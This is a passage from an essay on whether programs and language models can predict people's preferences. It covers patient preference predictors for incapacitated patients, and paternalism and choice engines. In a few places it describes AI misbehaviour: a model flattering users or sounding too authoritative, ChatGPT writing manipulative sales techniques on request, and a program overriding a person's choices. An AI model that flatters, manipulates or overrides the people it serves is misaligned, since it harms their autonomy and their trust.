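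When feelings are the right criterion, a program could do better than Anna by predicting her feelings more accurately than she does. Psychologists long stressed that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) reviewed recent studies and found underestimates and some accurate forecasts as well as overestimates.

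In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then reported their feelings nine times during that day and once at the end. They overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100. They also had some idea which days would be better than usual, but they exaggerated the difference. When someone predicted a day ten points better than their average, the day turned out about three points better.

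A rough calculation from the published figures suggests how a program could forecast people's positive feeling more accurately than they do. Their own forecasts miss by about 14 points. Predicting the person's average for every day misses by about 11.5, and moving each of their forecasts 70% of the way to that average misses by a little under 11. But neither method would help Anna choose between the walk and the museum. The first predicts the same feeling for both, and the second moves both of her forecasts toward her average by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

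The same limit applies to the most direct contest between people and a machine. Takano and Ehring, whose study Liepelt (2025), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences*, describes and partly repeats, compared people's forecasts of their own feelings with those of a Kalman filter. This is a formula that corrects its last forecast by a fraction K of its latest error:

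new forecast = old forecast + K × (latest feeling − old forecast).

If the old forecast was 60 and Anna now feels 50, a K of 0.3 gives a new forecast of 57. For forecasts one to three hours ahead, people made larger errors than the filter. The differences were moderate, about the size expected if the filter made smaller errors for 60% to 65% of people. One likely reason is that people assume they will keep feeling as they do now. Liepelt's bachelor's thesis found no significant difference at three and six hours, but it had only 30 students, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably. The filter uses only Anna's past feelings, so it would make the same forecast whether she was about to go sailing or stay at home.

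To compare the two, a program would need to learn what affects her feelings, and there is weaker evidence that programs can do this. In *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, machine-learning models that used data from people's phones and social lives explained about 6% of the variation in mood on average, and for some participants they did worse than a simple baseline. Language models can make general predictions about what makes people happy, but some are wrong. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' estimates of life satisfaction with survey answers. The models understated how much satisfaction rises with income and overstated how much it falls with unemployment and poor health. Three of them also predicted a strong benefit from education that the survey data barely show. A program that relied on those estimates would steer Anna towards another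 degree because it overstated how much the degree would improve her life satisfaction.

Other people's reports may be a better source. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others learned how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted more accurately, yet according to Discover Magazine, 84% of the women believed that imagining the date from the profile and photograph would be more accurate. A program could collect such reports from thousands of people, including those who took the option Anna turned down. Gilbert thinks this works because people mostly like the same things, and he guesses that two strangers' rankings of all human experiences would overlap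 by 99%. Much of that overlap must come from easy comparisons, such as his example of a weekend in Paris and a blow to the head, which people can make without a program.

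## Predicting what incapacitated patients would want

Unlike Anna, patients in a coma or with advanced dementia can't answer for themselves, so someone else has to evaluate the outcomes for them. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. Medical facts often don't settle the decision, because two patients with the same injury and the same odds may want different things, much as Anna and Ben did about the rain.

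In many Western countries, doctors first look for an advance directive, a document stating what treatment the patient would accept. If there is none, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. When nobody knows much about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for the patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if able, and a moral claim, that it is right to act on the answer. Answering the factual question means predicting someone else's evaluation, which both relatives and programs can attempt.

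### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask a comatose patient whether a relative guessed correctly, so they use imaginary cases. They might ask a patient to imagine being in a coma after a major stroke, with little chance of waking, and to say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped. A relative separately predicts the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

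*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gives a similar median of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. It also lists two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient talk about the subject, so conversation may sometimes help. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that conversation mainly makes relatives less likely to answer that they don't know.

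Some of the errors are systematic. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and predicted what their partners would choose. They predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. But when they decided for their partners, they were more inclined to accept a life-saving treatment that might reduce the partner's quality of life.

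### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler followed up the review with *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), which tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. Surveys had shown that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that most refuse it otherwise. The rule predicts that every patient will agree with this majority. It matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, and relatives matched them 78.4% of the time on the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the review's 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar conditions such as coma. Many of the scenarios gave no odds, so the researchers classified them by whether the wording was hopeful or gloomy.

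Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose that 78 of 100 patients in the same condition would refuse treatment. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right 78% of the time, but it is wrong about all 22 who want treatment. Relatives who are right 78% of the time about both kinds of patient would recognise about 17 of those 22, but would wrongly request treatment for about 17 of the other 78.

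The rule and the relatives are also more useful together. On these numbers, when the rule predicts refusal and a relative agrees, the prediction is right about 93% of the time. If the relative instead predicts that the patient would want treatment, each is equally likely to be right, because they have the same overall accuracy and the question is yes-or-no. Families and doctors could therefore use a group statistic to identify which cases deserve a longer conversation.

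In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imaginary situations. A doctor would then enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and condition into a program, which would estimate how likely the patient was to want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had already described three ways to use such an estimate. It could inform the patient's relatives, who would still decide, or it could replace their decision. The third option was to let people choose between these two uses in an advance directive.

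### Predicting from the patient's own records

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) begin *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Statistics might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own writings suggest she would want it.

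The proposed personalised predictor would be a language model trained further on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, social media posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Relatives could add what they know. The program would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were. Ideally, the patient would have agreed in advance to the use of this material. Where the law gives relatives authority over treatment, they would decide how much weight to give the prediction.

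Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that people don't need such a program if the records clearly show what the patient wanted, and that the program has little evidence to use if they don't. But a family with a day to decide can't read thirty years of emails, so a program that only found the right one would be useful. Prediction is harder when the patient never wrote about the subject, because the program must then combine many weak clues, such as remarks about independence or religion. Only testing can establish whether that works.

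### What the tests have found

The largest test so far used survey data and no personal writings. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) predicted whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data that hospitals would probably have, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

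*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated* (Meier and colleagues, 2024), from the same survey programme, found that 65.2% of older adults wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time, and the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate. This comparison is rough because the two samples may differ.

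Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of people knew the approximate chance that a 70-year-old would survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and that those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. Suppose Anna rates a good recovery at 100, a quick death at 20 and a drawn-out death after a failed attempt at 0. She should want resuscitation if the chance of a good recovery is above 20%. If she believes the chance is 40% when it is really 10%, she will choose resuscitation even though her ratings favor refusing it. A program trained to reproduce her answer would learn her mistaken forecast along with her values. A program that learned her ratings and used her doctors' estimate of the odds would recommend against resuscitation, which is probably closer to her considered preference.

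Tests of language models have been smaller and less direct. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report of this work, describes 50 synthetic patients derived from real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Synthetic patients have no relatives, so the claim that GPT-4 did about as well as surrogates relies on figures from other studies. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues add that the 70% came from data in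 which preferences were very similar, and that it remained unclear whether a model could predict how individuals differ.

In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan and colleagues had three experts grade a model's advice on 50 simulated cases. The advice averaged 3.92 out of 5 for medical good sense and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users, but doesn't give the number of users or the questions.

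Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are also encouraged by the 85% figure for simulated individuals and argue that similar accuracy would far exceed that of most relatives. But the 85% is the rate of agreement divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the relatives' 68% is the rate of agreement alone. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, relatives would also score 85% on the adjusted scale. None of these studies reports how often patients gave the same answer twice, so nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

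Hospitals do not yet appear to use any such system. In October 2025, researchers told Ars Technica that no hospital had deployed one (*Should an AI copy of you help decide*). A project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, was still at the conceptual stage. Its developers aimed for predictions that were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives' predictions are, and they could check a prediction only if the patient recovered. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and tested a full prototype of their own proposal.

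### Reasons, relatives and changes of mind

Critics of the population-based predictor argue that it ignores the patient's own reasons. Even if 90% of educated men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in advanced dementia, that statistic is not one of a particular man's reasons for refusing them. Earp and colleagues reply with the case of a relative who correctly reports what a patient wanted without knowing why. Few people would think that acting on this report disrespected the patient, so a surrogate does not need to understand the reasons. This reply works better for the personalised predictor than for the population-based one, because the relative's report counts on the strength of something the patient said, and a group statistic has no such link to the patient.

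However, Starke and another ethicist, Ralf Jox, warn that the language model in the personalised version could fall back on the most common view in its general training data, even after further training on one person. It might then express that view in the patient's own phrasing, which a grieving family would find hard to question. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing can settle. The tests would have to report accuracy separately for patients with unusual wishes.

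Another objection is that patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which patients had three main goals: to receive the treatment they would want, to spare their family the burden, and to have their family involved. No goal had a clear majority. Someone who puts family involvement first may reasonably accept a less accurate decision. But some people rank family involvement highly because they assume that their relatives know what they want. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave it priority after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

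*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many of those interviewed thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care. Earp and colleagues would let families choose whether to use the predictor, but would make its use the default if the patient had asked for it. That protects patients who record a wish about the process, but most people never complete an advance directive.

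A third difficulty is that healthy people may be wrong about what they will want when they are ill. Survey answers and old emails come mostly from people who were imagining an illness or not thinking about one at all, and people often misjudge even how they will feel tomorrow. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives and advance directives face the same problem. They suggest comparing predictions with the answers of people who are about to lose capacity, and again with the answers of those who recover. This would help, but illness can change what someone values, so an answer given after recovery may not show what the person wanted before.

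The reply is most convincing for a patient in a permanent coma, who has no newer preference that could conflict with the old one. A patient with dementia may have said years ago that living with dementia would be intolerable, but now seem to enjoy most days. Even a perfect prediction of the earlier wish would not settle what to do, because the moral part of substituted judgement, whether the earlier wish should prevail, would still be in dispute.

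### While the person can still answer

These studies weaken one argument for leaving evaluation to people, which is that only someone close to a person can tell what that person would want. Spouses and children who had known the patients for decades did no better on average than a rule based on opinion polls. But the comparisons used the patient's own answer as the standard, so no program could do better than the patient. A program that is right 70% of the time may be a sensible substitute for a relative who is right 68% of the time, but a poor one for Anna herself when a doctor can ask her.

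Earp and colleagues do want their predictor to depart in some cases from what a patient would actually have chosen. Their example is a patient who would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They think the predictor should disregard the fear and recommend the drip, based on the patient's deeper values. This is close to Kahneman's claim, but a test against patients' stated choices would count the recommendation as an error. A patient who is awake can hear the case for the drip and still refuse it.

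People can also use a predictor while they still have capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. In a similar study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in decisions about future care. Nine of them revised a preference while working through five scenarios. Some may have discovered what they wanted, and others may have deferred to the agent.

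## When the program's evaluation overrules the person's

Anna, like the patient who refuses a drip, can insist on a choice that others think is a mistake. She would lose that power if a program booked the walk after she had asked for the museum. The main objection to Kahneman's proposal is that it would be paternalistic. The strength of that objection depends on what the program treats as the right answer when it disagrees with her.

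### Kinds of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A seller who steers Anna to an expensive car to earn a commission is not paternalistic, and neither is a law that stops her from driving drunk, because it protects other people. Delegation isn't paternalistic either, since she has agreed to it. Thoma adds in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that an act is paternalistic only if the choice was the person's to make.

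Paternalism can concern means or ends. Suppose Anna wants the car that will cost her least over ten years and picks one that burns a lot of fuel. A program that steers her to a more efficient car corrects her means. If she wants a fast car and the program steers her to a safe one because it ranks safety above speed, it replaces her end with a different one.

John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859) but made an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Programs that plan someone's life mostly deal with risks rather than certain harms, so Mill's exception would rarely cover them.

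Paternalism also varies in how much freedom it leaves to refuse. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) applies this to programs that help employees choose a retirement plan. A program that only lists suitable plans need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles such as warnings and extra clicks in front of plans with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one forbids every plan but its own choice. Sunstein, a legal scholar, is known for defending "nudges", which steer people but let them refuse. The standard example is enrolling employees in a plan they are free to leave.

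### Noise, bias and the missing standard

Removing noise does not require anyone to decide what is good for Anna. Her five ratings of the museum averaged 78, and a program that uses 78 every week applies her values more steadily than she does. It will overrule her on the Saturday when she rates the museum at 90, but her other ratings can justify this, provided that her ratings vary by mistake and not because her wishes change.

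However, Anna's ratings alone do not show that they are 8 points too high. To correct the bias, the program needs other evidence, such as how she felt afterwards or how much other visitors enjoyed themselves. Anna might reject either as a measure of what a museum is worth. The program's designers are then choosing a standard for her, and acting on it against her wishes is paternalistic if she has not agreed to it, even if they chose well.

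Sometimes a person's own answers reveal a bias. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which students imagined running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane. A rival had just built a better and cheaper one. Asked whether to spend the last $1 million, 85% said yes. When researchers described the same decision without the earlier spending, most students said no. Anyone who gave both answers would contradict herself, but to tell which answer is wrong she also needs the principle that money already spent should not count. If she accepts that principle, a program that applies it to her choices is correcting her by her own standard.

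### Five standards

A program could measure Anna's choices against what she says, what her past choices indicate, what she would choose after careful thought, what is good for her, or its own standard of what is good. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a similar list in 2020. These five can conflict, as when Anna tells her program to renew a gym membership she used twice in the past year.

| Standard | What the program does |
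|---|---|
| Instructions | Renews the membership |
| Revealed preference | Lets it lapse, because she hardly ever goes |
| Considered preference | Buys a pass for single visits, which she would choose if she compared the costs |
| Welfare | Signs her up for a choir, because company improves her mood more than exercise does |
| The program's own view of the good | Enrols her in a philosophy course, because learning is worth more than comfort |

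Each step down the table allows the program to correct more kinds of mistake but requires it to assume more about her.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the first standard or something close to it. The company wants its models to follow instructions from itself, developers and users, and not to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for society on a very broad scale. But an instruction may not match what the person giving it wants. Anna, for example, may have forgotten how rarely she goes to the gym.

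The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economists should take people's choices as they are and leave improving people's goals to therapists. But the same choice can have several explanations. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied American gym members who paid more than $70 a month and went 4.3 times a month on average. The members paid over $17 a visit, when a pass would have cost $10 a visit. Their payments could mean that they overestimated how often they would go, or that they wanted a contract that made each extra visit free, to encourage themselves to go.

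Ludwig and colleagues defend considered preference, and Sunstein treats human welfare as the ultimate goal. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) also favour a welfare standard, but they object to expressing a person's well-being as a single utility number because this assumes that anything in a life can be traded for anything else. Following the economist Amartya Sen, they look at what a person is able to do and be. A two-storey house, for example, is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but may be dangerous for someone frail. They treat a person's freedom as the set of all the ways of living open to her. If a program correctly predicts that Anna will choose the walk and removes the museum from her options, she loses no expected utility, but on this view she is less free.

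Plato defended the last standard, since he wanted those who know what is good to rule everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a modern version, in which designers build a machine to do whatever is morally right because a better reasoner might find moral truths that people have missed. Bostrom also sees serious problems with this, including that people might not like the result. Kahneman's argument doesn't support this standard, because a program that has learned Anna's choices and removed the noise contains information about Anna, but no special information about whether philosophy is better than comfort.

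### Considered preference and the error term

Ludwig and colleagues write D for the choice a person makes and D* for her considered preference, which takes in all the information within reach at the time. Her error is the difference:

ε = D − D*.

They call D* the person's reflective equilibrium, a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to moral judgements. The definition concerns only the result, so a program could do much of the thinking for her. This makes the definition compatible with Kahneman's proposal.

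Three common approaches differ in what they assume about ε. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each save 5% of their pay. Carla is behind with her rent and needs cash more than a pension.

| | Saves now | Would save after careful thought | Error now | Error if a nudge moves everyone to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 10% | −5 | −2 |
| Ben | 5% | 8% | −3 | 0 |
| Carla | 5% | 2% | +3 | +6 |

Anyone who relies on revealed preference assumes that ε is zero, or small enough that people should be left alone. In this example, that would leave all three people's errors uncorrected. Anyone who uses a nudge assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, or at least that most people do and that the harm to the rest is acceptable. Moving everyone to 8% reduces the average size of the errors from 3.7 points to 2.7, but it doubles Carla's error.

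A recommender system, such as the software that suggests films, offers people what similar people have chosen. It assumes that errors average out to zero among similar people, so it would advise three similar people who each save 5% to keep saving 5%. Kahneman's view that human error is mostly noise is nearly the same assumption, applied to one person's choices over time.

Being able to opt out of a nudge may not protect Carla. Ludwig and colleagues argue that many people comply without noticing, so the fact that they stay in shows little about what suits them. More than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wish they had saved more, but someone who saves more today might run up credit card debt or visit her ageing parents less often to do so. Whether she is better off depends on how much those visits matter to her, which her bank records do not show.

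### Testing for a considered preference

Since nobody can observe D* directly, Ludwig and colleagues propose testing whether a decision is stable by giving a small random sample of a program's users extra information, opposing suggestions and different wordings of the same choice. If a user's decision does not change, researchers might in some circumstances treat it as her considered preference. Researchers could also use known biases. Some doctors are influenced by the patients they have just seen, so a diagnosis made after a mixture of positive and negative cases is probably closer to their considered judgement than one made after a dozen positives in a row.

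Ludwig and colleagues call the stability test imperfect. It can miss a mistake, because someone who wrongly believes that resuscitation usually works may keep choosing it however the question is worded, unless the extra information includes the true survival rate. It can also flag a mistake where there is none, because someone who values two options equally may switch every time. The test is therefore more useful for detecting an unconsidered choice between clearly different options than for confirming that a choice was considered.

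Nagaraj objects that the test covers too short a period. People may be content with a decision after careful thought but regret it years later, and Ludwig and colleagues exclude such regret by definition. Whether the regret shows a bad decision depends on its cause. If Ben buys a flat and an unforeseeable recession halves its value, his regret does not show that he chose badly. But if he finds that he hates commuting, as most people in his position could have told him, he overlooked something he could have learned beforehand, and a test lasting a few minutes would miss that.

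Nagaraj also doubts that programs can help people reflect as neutrally as Ludwig and colleagues hope. A program may flatter users by repeating their own views, or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking. Nagaraj suggests that a program might have to present opposing arguments and show how uncertain its answers are. People may also value a decision less if it does not feel like their own.

The framework also has no rule for cases where considered preference and predictable error conflict. Nagaraj asks for conditions that settle when the person's own view should come first and when someone may intervene. Without them, Ludwig and colleagues tell designers what to aim for but not how far they may go to achieve it.

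Nagaraj tried out the framework with a simulation in which two AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. One agent had a built-in bias towards the luxury car, against its own considered preference. A general message about the value of practicality did not overcome the bias, but the agent did overcome it when prompted to reconsider after picking the luxury car. Nagaraj specified the considered preference in advance, so the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out what that preference is.

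### One bet or a hundred

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who refused a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but was willing to take a hundred of them. Suppose Anna feels the same way. Each bet is worth $50 on average, so a hundred have an expected gain of $5,000. She loses money only if she wins 33 or fewer, which has about a one in 2,300 chance of happening. A program that turns down each bet when it is offered will almost certainly leave her poorer than one that takes them all.

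Her refusal of a single bet is hard to explain by an extra dollar mattering less to her the more she has. Under the common assumption that the value of money to her rises with the logarithm of her wealth, she should take the bet as long as she owns more than $200. She may instead dislike losing. If a loss of $100 feels as bad as a gain of $250 feels good, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 to her, so she refuses it. Two bets that she judges only by their total are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25, so she accepts them.

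Samuelson considered it a mistake to refuse one bet but accept a series of a hundred. Suppose a person would refuse a single bet whatever she had won or lost so far. After 99 bets she would refuse the hundredth, which makes the 99th the last, so she would refuse that too. By the same reasoning back to the first bet, anyone who follows expected utility theory and always refuses a single bet must also refuse a hundred. Her two preferences therefore conflict with the theory, but the argument doesn't establish which one she should give up. A program would refuse the bets if it learned from her single choices, but take them if it learned from her answer about the series.

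Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whether an artificial agent acts for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designers and regulators who set the rule for many such choices at once. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once may reasonably save the one. A designer who sets the rule for a hundred independent emergencies expects to save 150 people by taking the chance each time, compared with 100 by always choosing the certain rescue. The risk of saving fewer than 100 is 0.04%, the same as in the bets, because the gamble again needs at least 34 successes out of 100 to do better.

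Thoma concludes that a program acting for individuals should sometimes be cautious, while one acting for designers should ignore risk and maximise the average result. Such programs usually ignore risk whoever they act for, because they are built to maximise expected utility. If utility measures how good each result is, that calculation does not account for a person's dislike of risk itself.

A program that takes a hundred bets for Anna differs from one that takes a single bet for each of a hundred customers who would all have refused. Anna receives all the gains and bears all the losses, and Thoma notes that someone who often faces such risks may have reason to ignore risk in each of them. If Anna has said that she would accept the whole series, the first program serves her. The second program overrides every customer, and although the company can report an almost certain total gain of about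 $5,000, around fifty customers lose $100 each and the winners do not compensate them.

Even the first program also assumes that Anna can afford a run of early losses and that the bets are independent. If all hundred depend on the same event, such as a fall in share prices, they amount to a single bet to win $20,000 or lose $10,000. And if the program tells her about every result as it arrives, her dislike of losing makes the series feel like a loss of 2,500 on average, although she will be about $5,000 richer. That leaves open whether the program should count the money or her distress.

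The simplest solution is to show Anna the odds, ask her once about the whole series of bets, and treat her answer as a standing instruction. Thoma similarly suggests that users might set their own attitude to risk. If a program has to act without knowing the user's attitude, one principle Thoma mentions is to use the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could hold. For Anna, that means refusing the bets, at an average cost of $50 each.

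### The case for choice engines

Sunstein is more optimistic about correcting bias. A "choice engine" asks people about themselves and their preferences, then recommends an option. It might help someone find a laptop that weighs less than three pounds, or a car that costs little to run. Sunstein thinks AI could make these programs good enough to correct for missing information and common biases while leaving people free to ignore the advice.

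The main argument is that measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. According to Sunstein, calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than those who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in one large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing them. Home energy reports save money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. A program with information about each person could advise only those who would benefit.

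Sunstein's central example is present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. In one study, American car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already adjusted for the delay, as equal to 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. Suppose an efficient car costs $800 more and saves fuel worth $2,000 in today's money. These buyers would value the saving at $320 to $780, so they would turn the car down and lose $1,200. A choice engine could show them the full saving, mark the efficient car as best for them, and still let them buy a different one.

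Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Other studies find that buyers respond strongly to fuel prices, and in one case, telling them more about fuel costs did not change what they bought. Some of those who reject the efficient car may simply dislike it. Calling buyers' impatience a mistake also assumes that a person's present and future selves are one person whose well-being should be added together. Sunstein makes this assumption openly. It is a value judgement that a program would have to apply to people who may not share it.

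Sunstein treats freedom of choice as only a presumption. In his view, strong evidence that people are seriously harming their future selves could justify a mandate or a ban. By this reasoning, a choice engine that starts by giving advice could eventually remove options.

### Whether personal data answers the critics

Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He added that when society interferes in someone's private affairs, it relies on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. Personal data weakens this second objection. A program with Anna's records may have more accurate figures than she does for how far she drives or how often she goes to the gym, and it need not treat her as typical. Mill's claim about self-knowledge holds up better, since even the best simulations by Park and colleagues predicted people less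 well than their own earlier answers did.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that to correct a person's bias, a planner has to know how large it is, how far she already compensates for it, and how it interacts with her other biases. Suppose the efficient car would save Anna $2,000 in fuel. She thinks she drives twice as far as she does, so she expects to save $4,000, but she gives the future only half the weight she would after careful thought. The two errors cancel, and she values the saving correctly at $2,000. A program that corrected only her impatience would make her willing to pay up to $4,000 for a $2,000 saving.

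Data from her car would show the error about distance but not how much weight she ought to give the future, because that is not a fact about her driving. The program would have to ask her, or its designers would have to decide for her.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, makes a more basic criticism. They argue that economists who correct people's biases assume each person has an inner rational self, whose true preferences are merely distorted by psychology. Consider someone who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still want whichever he saw first. He has made no reasoning error that could be corrected to reveal what he really prefers. More data would only help a program predict more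 accurately how he responds to each display.

This is a serious objection to assuming that people always have a considered preference for a program to find. It is weaker when people want to correct their own choices, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did when they saw that they had been inconsistent. Sugden would rather give people the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. That is a sensible aim for the cafeteria, but it doesn't much help someone who has asked a program to choose her lunch, because the program must pick something.

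One way to reduce the problem is to let people set the correction themselves. Ludwig and colleagues' model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a savings scheme that the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. A company offered 315 employees a meeting with a financial adviser, and 286 were interested. Of those who met the adviser, 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% chose to wait until their next pay rise, and 16% chose neither. The adviser's software usually recommended the highest savings rate the rules allowed. In the adviser's experience, most workers who heard this did nothing, so the adviser limited the increase to five percentage points unless they said they were willing to do more.

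The software could calculate the best plan for someone who cared only about retirement, but it took a conversation to find out what else each employee needed the money for. The take-up figures show that people who want help with a bias may choose different amounts of help, though they do not prove that the employees were better off. A program could have the same conversation at much lower cost.

### Who runs the program, and what it does to preferences

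All of this assumes the program is trying to help. Sunstein warns that a provider might use the same knowledge of a person's biases to exploit them. An employer could enrol people in a retirement plan with high fees and count on them not to switch. If savings grow at 4% a year after fees instead of 5%, they are worth about a quarter less after thirty years. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it produced ten techniques, along with remarks about ethics. Sunstein wants the law to protect users of choice engines, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than an alternative in every respect.

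A program that works for the buyer could also protect her from confusing terms. Ludwig and colleagues gave a language model two confusing credit card offers, and it explained the late fees and benefits plainly. They expect this approach to keep working longer than a fixed disclosure rule, because the program can adapt when the card company changes its wording. The program helps only if the card company does not own or pay for it.

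Measuring a preference can affect it, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*. Even a program designed to help may therefore change the preferences it is meant to learn. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference before. If Anna has no preference between the walk and the museum, a program that asks her to choose may create the preference it then records.

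Over time, such changes can make a program look better than it is. Suppose Anna chooses walks on 60% of Saturdays, and a program that always predicts a walk is right 60% of the time. The program fills her phone with pictures of hills and finds her walking companions. A year later she walks on 90% of Saturdays, so the same prediction is right 90% of the time, even though the program has learned nothing about her. She might also pass the stability test more easily, because new arguments are less likely to change a habit.

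Anna may still be glad of the change. Teachers and doctors also shape what people want, and a smoker who asks for help wants the program to change a preference. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose judging programs by how people's preferences develop over time. They want changes that people endorse on reflection and that are based on accurate information, without manipulation. But Anna's approval after a year of walking may itself result from the program's influence. Her approval would be better evidence if she had also agreed beforehand to let the program encourage her to walk.

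### What developers tell their assistants

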